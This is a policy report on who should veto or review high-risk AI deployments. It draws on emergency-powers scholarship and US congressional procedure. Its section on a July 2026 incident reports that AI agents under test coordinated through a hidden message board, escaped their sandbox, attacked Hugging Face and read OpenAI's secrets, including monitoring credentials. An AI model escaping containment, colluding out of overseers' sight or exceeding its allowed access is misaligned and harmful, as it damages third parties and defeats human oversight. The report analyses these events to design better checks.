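# Who should veto or review high-risk AI deployment decisions

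## The decision to deploy and the ways it can be checked

A deployment decision is the choice to put an AI system to use, whether through public release, inside the company that built it, or in a government agency. Most such decisions matter little to outsiders, but a few could plausibly lead to mass casualties, very large damage, a system beyond human control, or serious abuse of state power. These are high-risk deployments. They mostly involve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws usually identify by the computing power used in training and the size of the developer. Various proposals would let legislatures, courts, expert agencies, ministers or groups of residents chosen by lot veto or review these deployments. A veto is the power to stop a deployment by refusing a required approval or ordering a halt, while review is the power to examine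 someone else's decision and uphold, change or annul it.

The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" in a different sense from this report. It applies the term "high-risk AI system" to systems for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and to safety components of products such as medical devices. In this report, whether a deployment is high-risk depends on how much harm it could cause, whatever the system's purpose. This includes frontier models, which the Act covers separately. A tool that sorts job applications can be high-risk under the Act without threatening a mass disaster.

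In the United States, the developer decides whether to deploy a high-risk AI system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. The accord that six technology chiefs signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Congress had not agreed by December on what a federal law should contain.

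### Where someone decides

Training comes before deployment and is the easiest stage to stop, because the developer can halt a run at any hour and lose only time and money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for requiring safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) continues.

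The next stage is internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than those released to customers. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read the company's code or launch training runs. The firm can switch the system off, but it may not be able to undo what the system has already done, which may include helping to build its successor.

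In a limited release, the developer gives access only to chosen users. OpenAI, for example, runs a trusted-access programme for security teams, so it knows who the users are and can cut them off. In a general release, anyone can use the model. It usually still runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can add filters or withdraw it, but neither step can recover malicious code that a user has already written with the model.

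Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, differs from other kinds of deployment because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Once copies spread, no order can stop all of them from being used, so a release has to be stopped before publication. Theft has the same effect, so control over the weights matters from training onward. A government agency can begin using a model at any of these points. It can later stop using the system, but the harm from an arrest or military strike based on the system's output may be irreversible.

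OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. The law is less clear about what counts as deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most cases "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper are more cautious, noting that the California and New York statutes mention internal use but leave key terms undefined, and that a federal bill would enforce its rules only at external release.

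### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a command line. These agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI had left off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct route to the internet.

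The sandbox had one opening, an internal service called Artifactory that fetched software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory and then used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the agents' message board, though the leaders of the response did not know the board existed. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and a new way out of the sandbox.

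The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Agents executed code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July. By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

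A veto on public release would not have prevented this. The model that did most of the work was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI (2026) stated a week after its first disclosure that it had never planned to release it, so there was no release decision to veto. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, also took part, but blocking its release would not have stopped the test. A release veto might even lead to more such tests, because the approving body would want to know how well a model can hack before deciding, and OpenAI ran ExploitGym partly to work out what safeguards deployment would need.

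The useful moments for a check were in late May, on 27 June and before the restart in July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the missed warnings is the company's own, and outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published review.

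Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws investigators' attention away from management's decisions. The chronology supports this, because people chose to let the tests continue, and a reviewer could have examined those choices.

### What form a check can take

Checks on a deployment decision differ in who has to act, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the reviewing body does nothing. The last of these, the default rule, often decides the outcome because reviewers are busy and not responding is easy.

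| Check | How it works | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The developer may not deploy until a body agrees | The developer applies; the reviewer answers | The developer | No deployment |
| Waiting period | The developer gives notice and waits a fixed time | The reviewer, before time runs out | The reviewer | Deployment goes ahead |
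| Order to halt | A body stops a planned or running deployment | The reviewer | Usually the reviewer | Deployment continues |
| Court review | A judge examines the decision after a challenge | Someone with the right to sue | Usually the challenger | The decision stands |
| Renewal vote | Permission ends on a set date, called a sunset, unless a body votes to extend it | Those who want to continue | Those who want to continue | Deployment stops |
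| Duty to report | The developer informs an authority of a deployment or an accident | The developer | Nobody | Deployment continues |

*The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) places risk regulation on a range from highly precautionary licensing to light-touch self-regulation, with prior approval at the strict end. Review can start well before a product is sold. Kwon and Casper note that a pharmaceutical company submits trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. OpenAI has endorsed part of this approach, proposing in November 2026 that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). However, it addressed the proposal to other developers, and such a requirement does little unless someone has the power to reject a developer's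 evidence as inadequate.

A waiting period is less restrictive. Under American merger law, for example, large companies must notify the authorities of a deal and wait, usually for thirty days. They may then close the deal unless the authorities ask for more information or go to court.

Normally, whoever wants to halt an activity has to make the effort to stop it, but a rule can make stopping the default. Since the July attack, OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its Control Room system also cuts off frontier research models whenever Control Room itself becomes unavailable. On 27 June, the default had been to continue, and the evaluation carried on.

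Court review tends to come late. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and at least 80 other incidents on 16 November 2026, four months after the hack (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). OpenAI disputes the state's description of events. A suit can still shape later conduct, and the state has asked the court to order safeguards.

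A duty to report incidents does not stop a deployment by itself, though other checks may depend on the information reported. California gives developers 15 days to notify a state office of a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack, because it applies only to incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In Europe, it seems unsettled whether the reporting rules cover a model used only internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubts that they do, while Kwon and Casper, writing before the attack, read them as applying throughout a model's life.

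A decision can also pass to another body when the first one fails to act. Under a proposed US whistleblower law described in Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, a worker could go to federal court if the Department of Labor had not ruled on a complaint within 180 days. This would prevent a hostile department from stalling the complaint indefinitely.

### Private and state deployers

The government can check a private firm's decision to deploy an AI system from outside, by refusing permission, issuing orders or suing. But a ministry or army that wants to deploy one is part of the same executive that would ordinarily do the checking.

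An essay in Asterisk describes a US case in which the Department of Defense tried to designate Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic was acting as a check on the state, but a weak one, because a government can punish a supplier or buy from a competitor. The essay concludes that oversight should not depend on the executive's goodwill, noting that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in his first week. It also acknowledges that spreading authority slows down a good government as well as a bad one.

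### What makes a good reviewer

Six criteria are relevant to who should hold these powers: speed, access to information, expertise, independence from whoever makes the deployment decision, legitimacy, and the harm from each kind of error.

How fast a reviewer must act depends on the decision. Much of the intrusion at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, according to Constantin, and no legislature or court could have stepped in that quickly. Only a switch inside the company works that fast. OpenAI says its switch can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But about six weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the restart of the tests on 8 July, which would have given even a fairly slow body enough time to act if it had known.

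A public release generates user reports, press coverage and outside research. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates none of these, so regulators cannot independently tell which systems exist. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors access to model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These assessors depend on the company under review for their access, which puts access and independence in some tension. Independence means that whoever makes the deployment decision cannot remove, defund or overrule the reviewer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not meet the last condition, since company leaders can reject its recommendations.

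Reviewers need expertise because the evidence can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's specialists had signs of the message board in front of them and missed their significance. Kaminski observes that expert agencies run risk regulation more often than courts do. She also warns that such regulation assumes society will use the technology and need only fix its faults. Whether to accept the risk at all is a political question, so the reviewer also needs legitimacy. The people who would bear the harm need a reason to accept the reviewer's right to decide for them.

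Any reviewer will sometimes approve a dangerous deployment or block a safe one. OpenAI's leaders emphasize the harm of wrongly refusing. In Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman argues that some risks emerge only once a product is used in the outside world, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describes building systems in isolation until they are finished as the most frightening course. They have a product to sell, but their argument has force, since nobody understands a model well before people have used it. It supports gradual release that the developer can reverse. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a model's weights, because a reviewer can reverse a mistaken refusal later but cannot recall weights that have been published.

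## What the study of emergency powers says about checking a fast decision-maker

In a war, an uprising or an epidemic, a president or prime minister usually knows more than parliament and the courts do, and can act sooner. Ginsburg and Versteeg's *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive* describes the conventional view that the executive must hold emergency power because only it has the speed, information and decisiveness to handle a sudden crisis. An AI developer has much the same advantages over an outside reviewer, since it sees the test results first and can release or restart a system before anyone else has read them. Researchers on emergency powers study what slower and less informed bodies can still do to check such a decision-maker.

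This research also draws on a long record, which AI regulation lacks. A state of emergency is a declared period in which a government has extra powers and people usually lose some of their rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, report that about nine in ten constitutions provide for one. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments did so on health grounds during the COVID-19 pandemic. These cases all involve governments, so the lessons transfer more easily to a ministry deploying an AI system than to a private firm.

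### The Roman rule

In *The law of the exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) take one of their models from the Roman Republic. When the Senate judged that the city was in danger, it advised the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator, and one of them appointed someone other than himself. The dictator could set aside many ordinary legal protections, but he had to give up the office within six months and could not extend his own term. Ferejohn and Pasquino derive from this the rule that whoever declares an emergency must not exercise the emergency powers.

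The rule addresses a conflict of interest, since someone who gains power from a finding of danger has a reason to find danger. With AI the incentive is usually the opposite, because a developer that profits from a deployment has a reason to find it safe, but somebody else should still make the finding. Roman history also shows the rule's limits. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had the support of armies, and no appointing body could remove them.

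Some modern constitutions let the same person declare an emergency and use the emergency powers. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president does both, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of the two chambers of parliament and the Constitutional Council. Charles de Gaulle invoked the article in April 1961, when generals in Algeria attempted a coup. The crisis arguably lasted four days (DeVore 2020, *Fortifying American Emergency Power*), but he kept the powers for five months. Since a 2008 amendment, the Constitutional Council must give a public opinion after 60 days on whether the conditions for emergency powers still hold.

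France is not unusual. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that, among countries whose constitutions provided for a state of emergency, the share in which the head of state could declare one rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017. Some heads of state are ceremonial, so these figures overstate how often the same person declares an emergency and then uses the powers. Over the same period, the share of these constitutions that require another body to approve the declaration rose from 44% to 56%. Such approval is a weaker safeguard than the Roman one, because the approving body often has to vote after the government has acted and told the public that the country is in danger.

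Ferejohn and Pasquino also describe a legislative model, in which parliament passes an ordinary law that gives the executive special powers for a time. Parliament is then supposed to monitor how the government uses them, investigate abuses and decide whether to extend them. This keeps the executive dependent on parliament for its powers, but temporary laws tend to stay in force. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency under a 1955 statute, initially for 12 days. Parliament kept renewing it until late 2017, and then wrote several of the powers into permanent law.

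### Ackerman's rising majorities

In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written in response to the September 11 attacks, the Yale constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop that kind of drift. The executive could act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter, which Ackerman puts at about a week if it is already in session. A simple majority could then keep the emergency going for about two months. Another two months would take 60% of the vote, the next two 70%, and every extension after that 80%. The emergency would end if a vote fell short or nobody called one.

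A government normally controls a majority in the legislature, or has many allies there, so it can win ordinary renewal votes indefinitely. Under Ackerman's schedule, the government's opponents gradually gain control of the decision. After roughly six months, a group slightly larger than a fifth of the legislature can end the emergency. Because the government can foresee this, it has a reason to drop its most disputed measures early and prepare for the date when the powers run out.

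Opponents cannot use such a vote well if they know only what the government chooses to tell them. Ackerman therefore wants opposition parties to hold a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and he would require the executive to give those committees its documents promptly.

South Africa has a milder version in force. Under its 1996 constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of members, any later one needs 60%, and no extension can last longer than three months.

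Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each extension of an emergency would do little in the first weeks after a shock. The French National Assembly passed the first extension of the 2015 emergency by 551 votes to 6, enough to meet any of his thresholds. The requirement starts to matter once fear subsides and opponents are willing to vote no. But a minority could then end emergency powers that the country still needs, or demand unrelated concessions for its votes.

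For AI, the schedule would suit long-lasting permissions, such as a ministry's permission to keep using a surveillance model. It would have no effect on an intrusion that is over in three days. It also works only if the activity can be stopped when permission lapses, as it can when the model runs on the developer's servers, so it would not work for published weights.

### Whether law can bind the executive at all

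Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think that legislatures and courts cannot do what schemes like Ackerman's require of them. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that a legislature cannot keep up with a modern executive in a crisis. Its hundreds of members must agree before it can act, its information comes largely from the agencies it is meant to oversee, and members of the president's party gain little from embarrassing the president. Courts have to wait for someone to bring a case, and by the time a case reaches them, the government has made the main decisions. Judges also tend to defer to the government because they know they lack its information. Posner and Vermeule count laws such as the US National Emergencies Act among the failed attempts to constrain the executive.

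They think politics still restrains presidents, mainly through elections, public opinion and the need for cooperation from people who may not trust them. A president who wants that trust has to earn it by doing things an untrustworthy president would avoid, such as appointing members of the other party, setting up an independent commission or opening records that could prove embarrassing. If the same holds for AI, a legislature with a veto over deployments would approve nearly everything, and developers would restrain themselves mostly for fear of losing customers, staff and public support.

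This argument has a gap because voters and customers can only punish what they know about, and much of what they know comes from the hearings, lawsuits and compulsory reports that Posner and Vermeule consider weak. For example, the public first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Voluntary signals have a similar problem, since leaders with a lot to hide have less reason to send them.

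Legislators and judges may also be unwilling to act when they could. *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic*, an article about COVID-19, describes emergencies as a chance for executives to consolidate power just when parliaments and courts are least keen to take responsibility. A rule that ends the power unless the legislature votes to continue it can help with this reluctance, because members can no longer avoid responsibility by doing nothing.

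### Breaking the law openly, or staying within it

Lawyers also disagree about whether a government facing disaster should stay within the law. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the field into legalists, who want entirely legal responses and usually write constraints on emergency powers into the constitution, and extralegalists, who hold that some crises call for action outside the law.

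Oren Gross, in "Chaos and Rules" (2003), takes the extralegal side largely to protect the law. When a court stretches a rule to cover an extreme measure, the stretched rule remains available to the next government after the crisis. Gross would rather have officials who believe they must break the law openly acknowledge what they did and submit to the public's judgment. The public or its representatives can then ratify the act, for example by passing a law that protects the official from liability, or refuse and let the courts punish the official. Gross hopes that officials who cannot be sure of forgiveness will break the law only when the danger is real.

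David Dyzenhaus replies for the legalists in *The Constitution of Law* (2006) that the law no longer restrains officials once they expect the public to forgive them. A frightened public may forgive a great deal, especially when the people harmed belong to an unpopular minority. He is equally worried by "grey holes", review procedures so thin that the government can do as it pleases and still claim that a court has looked at the matter. He regards these as worse than having no law at all, because they make arbitrary decisions look lawful.

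Dyzenhaus suggests designing reviewers for the job. One of his examples is the UK's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears challenges to deportation on national security grounds. Its members can examine secret intelligence, and security-cleared lawyers called special advocates can contest that evidence for the person facing deportation. Once the advocates have seen the evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with that person. The arrangement has obvious faults, but it shows that secrecy is a poor reason for having no review. An AI developer that wants to keep its model's details from competitors would have little reason to object to a similar closed procedure.

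Gross's proposal is most useful for AI when the unauthorised act is shutting down a model. If an engineer does this without permission, reports it at once and accepts a review afterwards, the company can usually recover from the loss. The proposal is a poor rule for deployment, because a developer that deploys first and seeks approval afterwards may do harm that no ratification or punishment can undo.

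### What difference constitutional limits make

Most of these arguments rest on reasoning and a handful of famous cases. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt looked for patterns across countries, building an Index of Emergency Powers from 351 current and former constitutions. The index averages six components, each scaled from 0 to 1. Three measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who has to approve, and which events qualify. The other three measure the powers the government gains, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property.

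A score of 1 would mean that the constitution sets no effective limits. Ghana's 1957 constitution scores 0.14 and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies have the same average, 0.31, so it is hard to tell how free a country is from the text of its constitution alone. The index also leaves out ordinary statutes, which contain most of the United States' emergency powers.

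Using this index, the two economists found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when the constitution makes it easy to do so. They found no such effect for emergencies declared over political turmoil. A plausible explanation is that procedural hurdles deter a government that merely finds extra powers convenient much more than one that thinks its survival is at stake.

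They also asked whether stronger powers save lives. They chose natural disasters between 1990 and 2011 because governments do not cause earthquakes or storms, and used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries. They controlled for the number of people each disaster affected, income, population and type of government. More people died where constitutions gave the executive more powers during an emergency, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association. How easily a government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths.

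Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims, but they found no significant difference between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not. Powers that were never activated are unlikely to have caused deaths, so permissive provisions may partly be a sign of a badly run state. The study gives little reason to think that looser limits cause deaths, but it also counts against the claim that governments need looser limits to prevent them.

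Governments do not always obey the constitutional limits on their emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations as unlawful, or about one in seven. Autocracies violated their constitutions more often than democracies did. Unlawful declarations were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve. This does not necessarily count against adding reviewers, since it may only mean that each added requirement is one more that a government can skip.

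*Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies during COVID-19. The risk was also higher in countries with a better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. Perhaps countries with a strong rule of law have more detailed rules for a hurried government to break, though that is a guess. The result for permissive provisions is easier to interpret, since it means that giving the executive more room did not keep it within the law.

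### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if, hypothetically, 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have begun to erode in a given year, 7 would under an emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the direction of the finding seems more certain than its size.

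*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes how the two researchers matched 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down with two datasets on declared emergencies. The cases came from ratings by more than 3,000 country experts in the Varieties of Democracy project, and the researchers controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a serious decline, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

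This evidence doesn't establish whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already intends to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency to help do so, and an armed revolt may cause both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney allowed for this in their first edition, which compared emergencies to a fever, a symptom that may also worsen the illness.

Turkey shows how hard it is to separate the effect of emergency powers from the effect of a leader's intentions. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdogan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. Turkish democracy had been weakening before the coup attempt, but the emergency gave Erdogan a quick and formally legal way to do all this. Tighter rules would have denied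 him at least some of those powers, even if they could not have changed his intentions.

A government can also get around rules that apply only to formal emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute compared five stable democracies that later declined, and found that their governments used formal emergency powers, extraordinary powers that worked the same way without the legal label, and ordinary measures presented as urgent and necessary. A check on AI that applied only to a "release" would have the same weakness, since a developer could call a wide launch a preview.

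### Checks during the pandemic

The most direct test of Posner and Vermeule's claim comes from COVID-19. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveyed more than 100 countries during the first months of the pandemic and found that in many of them, other institutions had not given way to the executive. Courts insisted that governments follow the correct procedure for declaring an emergency, reviewed restrictions on rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Legislatures oversaw the response and often passed new laws for it, and regional governments resisted some national decisions. In a draft from June 2020, 58% of the countries surveyed had relied on legislation and only 36% had declared a state of emergency.

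Ginsburg and Versteeg also think these checks can improve the response. According to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *New article by CCP co-director explores executive power in times of pandemic*, they argue that when a government has many possible responses, several institutions are more likely than an executive alone to choose one that reflects local preferences, avoids discrimination and ends on time.

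A survey of this kind can show that courts and legislatures acted, but it is less able to show that they changed the outcome. A government that loses in court can often issue a similar rule with better documentation, and a legislature that passes an emergency law may only be giving the executive what it asked for. The survey also covers only the opening months of the pandemic. *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic* calls the crisis a textbook example of executives using an emergency to gain power. Countries differed widely, so each account probably describes some of them well.

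Posner and Vermeule's claim that courts and legislatures cannot check an executive in a crisis does not hold in general, because many acted early in the pandemic to do so. The claim is harder to dismiss when the executive controls the information about the crisis. During the pandemic, many governments published infections and deaths every day, outside scientists could analyse the figures, and courts had time to hear cases. Ginsburg and Versteeg caution that the older theories grew out of national security crises and may not suit other kinds. By the same reasoning, the pandemic may be a poor guide to crises that unfold in secret.

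When an AI system is released publicly, courts and legislatures can review the decision using outside evidence. Internal deployment is closer to a national security crisis because the developer holds the records. Posner and Vermeule's pessimism about such review deserves the most weight there, although a legislature can pass a law that changes who holds the information.

### Four rules for design

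The literature best supports a rule that whoever wants to use a power should not decide whether the conditions for using it exist. For AI, this means that the developer or ministry behind a deployment should not make the final decision on whether it is safe enough, or on whether an emergency justifies skipping the usual review. The separation fails if the party seeking to use the power can dismiss or overrule the body that decides, as OpenAI's leaders can overrule their Safety Advisory Group. DeVore would require agreement within a body of several members, which makes it harder for one ally of the government to approve a request without scrutiny. Using a separate body also takes longer, so in urgent cases the developer or ministry needs a brief period in which it can act provisionally, as in the first week of Ackerman's proposal.

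Permission should also last only a short time. De Gaulle could choose when his emergency powers ended, and he kept them for five months, well after the reason for them had passed. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that 35.9% of constitutions in 2017 set a fixed period for emergencies or made extensions depend on the legislature, up from just under 19% in 1979. No cross-national study has established the best length, and Ackerman's two months are a matter of judgment. For an AI system, the term should probably depend on how quickly the system changes, with a new decision whenever the developer substantially increases its abilities or gives it wider access. If terms are very short, though, reviewers who face constant renewals may stop reading them.

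When a term runs out and nobody acts, the power should end. Those who want to continue it must then win the votes, and a divided or timid legislature cannot prolong it by staying silent. The rule applies to governments that restrict AI as well as to those that deploy it. If a ministry's permission to use a model lapses, the ministry has to stop using it, and if a minister's emergency order against a developer lapses, the developer may resume. Letting an order lapse is dangerous when the hazard remains, so the ministry needs enough time before the deadline to argue for renewal.

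Forced disclosure has the widest support, because even writers who disagree about everything else depend on it. Ackerman's opposition needs documents to vote sensibly, Gross's public cannot judge an act it has not heard about, and the political pressure that Posner and Vermeule rely on depends on people knowing the facts. A duty to report is not enough, though, because a developer cannot report what it has failed to notice. In early July, the leaders of OpenAI's response missed the agents' message board, and a reviewer who relied on their reports would have missed it too. Reviewers of the most dangerous systems therefore need direct access to the logs.

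## Approval votes and vetoes by legislatures

To check a powerful official, the law can let a legislature cancel a decision after the official makes it, or require the legislature's approval before the decision takes effect or continues. The United States relies on cancellation for presidential emergencies, and over fifty years this has done little to restrain presidents.

### How Congress lost its veto

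In 1972 a Senate committee set out to study the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 and found four emergencies still in force. It also found 470 provisions that gave presidents extra powers in an emergency. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024), the committee blamed Congress for handing over these powers without considering their combined effect.

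Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president can still declare an emergency alone, and a declaration now makes available about 150 powers in other statutes. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) notes that the Act neither defines an emergency nor requires the president to make specific findings. An emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it.

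The check on this was a legislative veto, a vote that cancels an executive act without passing a new law. The two houses could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each and does not go to the president. The Act set deadlines so that leaders could not block a resolution by delaying it. A committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution, and the chamber then has three days to vote. The other chamber follows the same timetable, so the process should take no more than 36 days if the houses agree on the text.

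The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, an immigration judge had suspended his deportation, and the House of Representatives had voted to cancel the suspension. The Court held that a vote changing someone's legal rights is lawmaking, so under the Constitution the measure must pass both houses and then go to the president to sign or veto. The Court soon applied the same reasoning to vetoes that both houses had passed.

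In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under the 1976 version, simple majorities in both houses could end an emergency whatever the president thought. So Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, was mistaken when he argued that it made little practical difference because Congress and a president who disagreed would reach the same impasse either way.

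The Congressional Research Service counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency up to February 2025 in its report *National Emergencies Act* (2025). One became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. President Biden signed it, although his administration had opposed it and planned to end the emergency a month later. In nearly half a century, Congress never ended an emergency over a president's veto. It voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the first veto, and the Senate fell seven short on the second.

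Congress didn't object to every emergency that continued. In 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end five older emergencies, which supported sanctions connected with countries such as Syria and Libya, and no resolution got more than 30 votes. But the Act was also supposed to make each house consider every emergency every six months. A Senate committee did so twice in 1980, for the emergency over Iran. The research service found no public record of Congress again considering whether to end an emergency until 2005.

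### Stopping the clock

On 1 February 2025 President Trump declared the emergencies that he used to impose tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. Democrats could not expect to override a veto, but the deadlines in the National Emergencies Act let them force a vote. In March the House's Republican leaders blocked them from doing so by adding a provision to the rule for debating a government funding bill (Roll Call, *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems*, 2025).

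Under the provision, section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 211* (2025), each remaining day of the 2025 session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions ending an emergency declared on 1 February. Members can force such a resolution out of committee only after 15 calendar days, so opponents of the emergency could no longer force a vote, though House leaders could still allow one.

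The Senate voted in April 2025 to end the emergency used to impose tariffs on Canada, and did so again that October by 50 to 46. Senator Kaine's office acknowledged in *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada* that the October vote would have no effect while the House refused to act. Successive House rules blocked a vote there until 10 February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat another extension by 217 to 214, according to States Newsroom's *In rebuke of Trump, US House opens the door to votes* (2026). The next day, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency. The Senate sent the resolution to its Finance Committee, and LegiList (2026) showed no further action by August.

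The debate before the House vote also exposed a weakness in the resolution. In the Congressional Record (2026), the Democrat Gregory Meeks treated it as a vote on tariffs and the cost of living, while the Republican Brian Mast insisted it was about fentanyl, the stated reason for the emergency. Both had a point, because the resolution would have ended the whole emergency, and members could not keep the finding about drugs while rejecting the tariffs. A vote on whether AI poses an emergency would have the same problem. Members can more sensibly judge a particular use of a particular system.

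Democrats have used similar rules. In 2019 their House majority switched off the fast procedure for future votes on the border emergency, although it scheduled its own vote first. In June 2021 it switched off the procedure for a Republican resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency. The sponsor introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House then switched off the procedure for every resolution of that kind.

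The Constitution lets each house of Congress set its own rules, so no statute can guarantee members a vote, but a statute can determine what happens without one. If the tariff emergency had needed approval from Congress to continue, the president's allies would have needed a vote, and stopping the clock to prevent one would not have saved the emergency.

### The votes each rule requires

The table shows how many votes a president needs to keep a power and how many votes opponents need to end it. It assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, and ignores the vice president's power to break ties in the Senate.

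| Rule | What opponents need | What the president needs |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative veto, as in 1976 | 218 representatives and 51 senators | A majority in either house |
| Joint resolution that the president can veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |
| Power lapses unless Congress approves | A majority in either house | 218 representatives and 51 senators |

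The present rule lets a president keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of one house, whereas an approval rule would require a majority in both.

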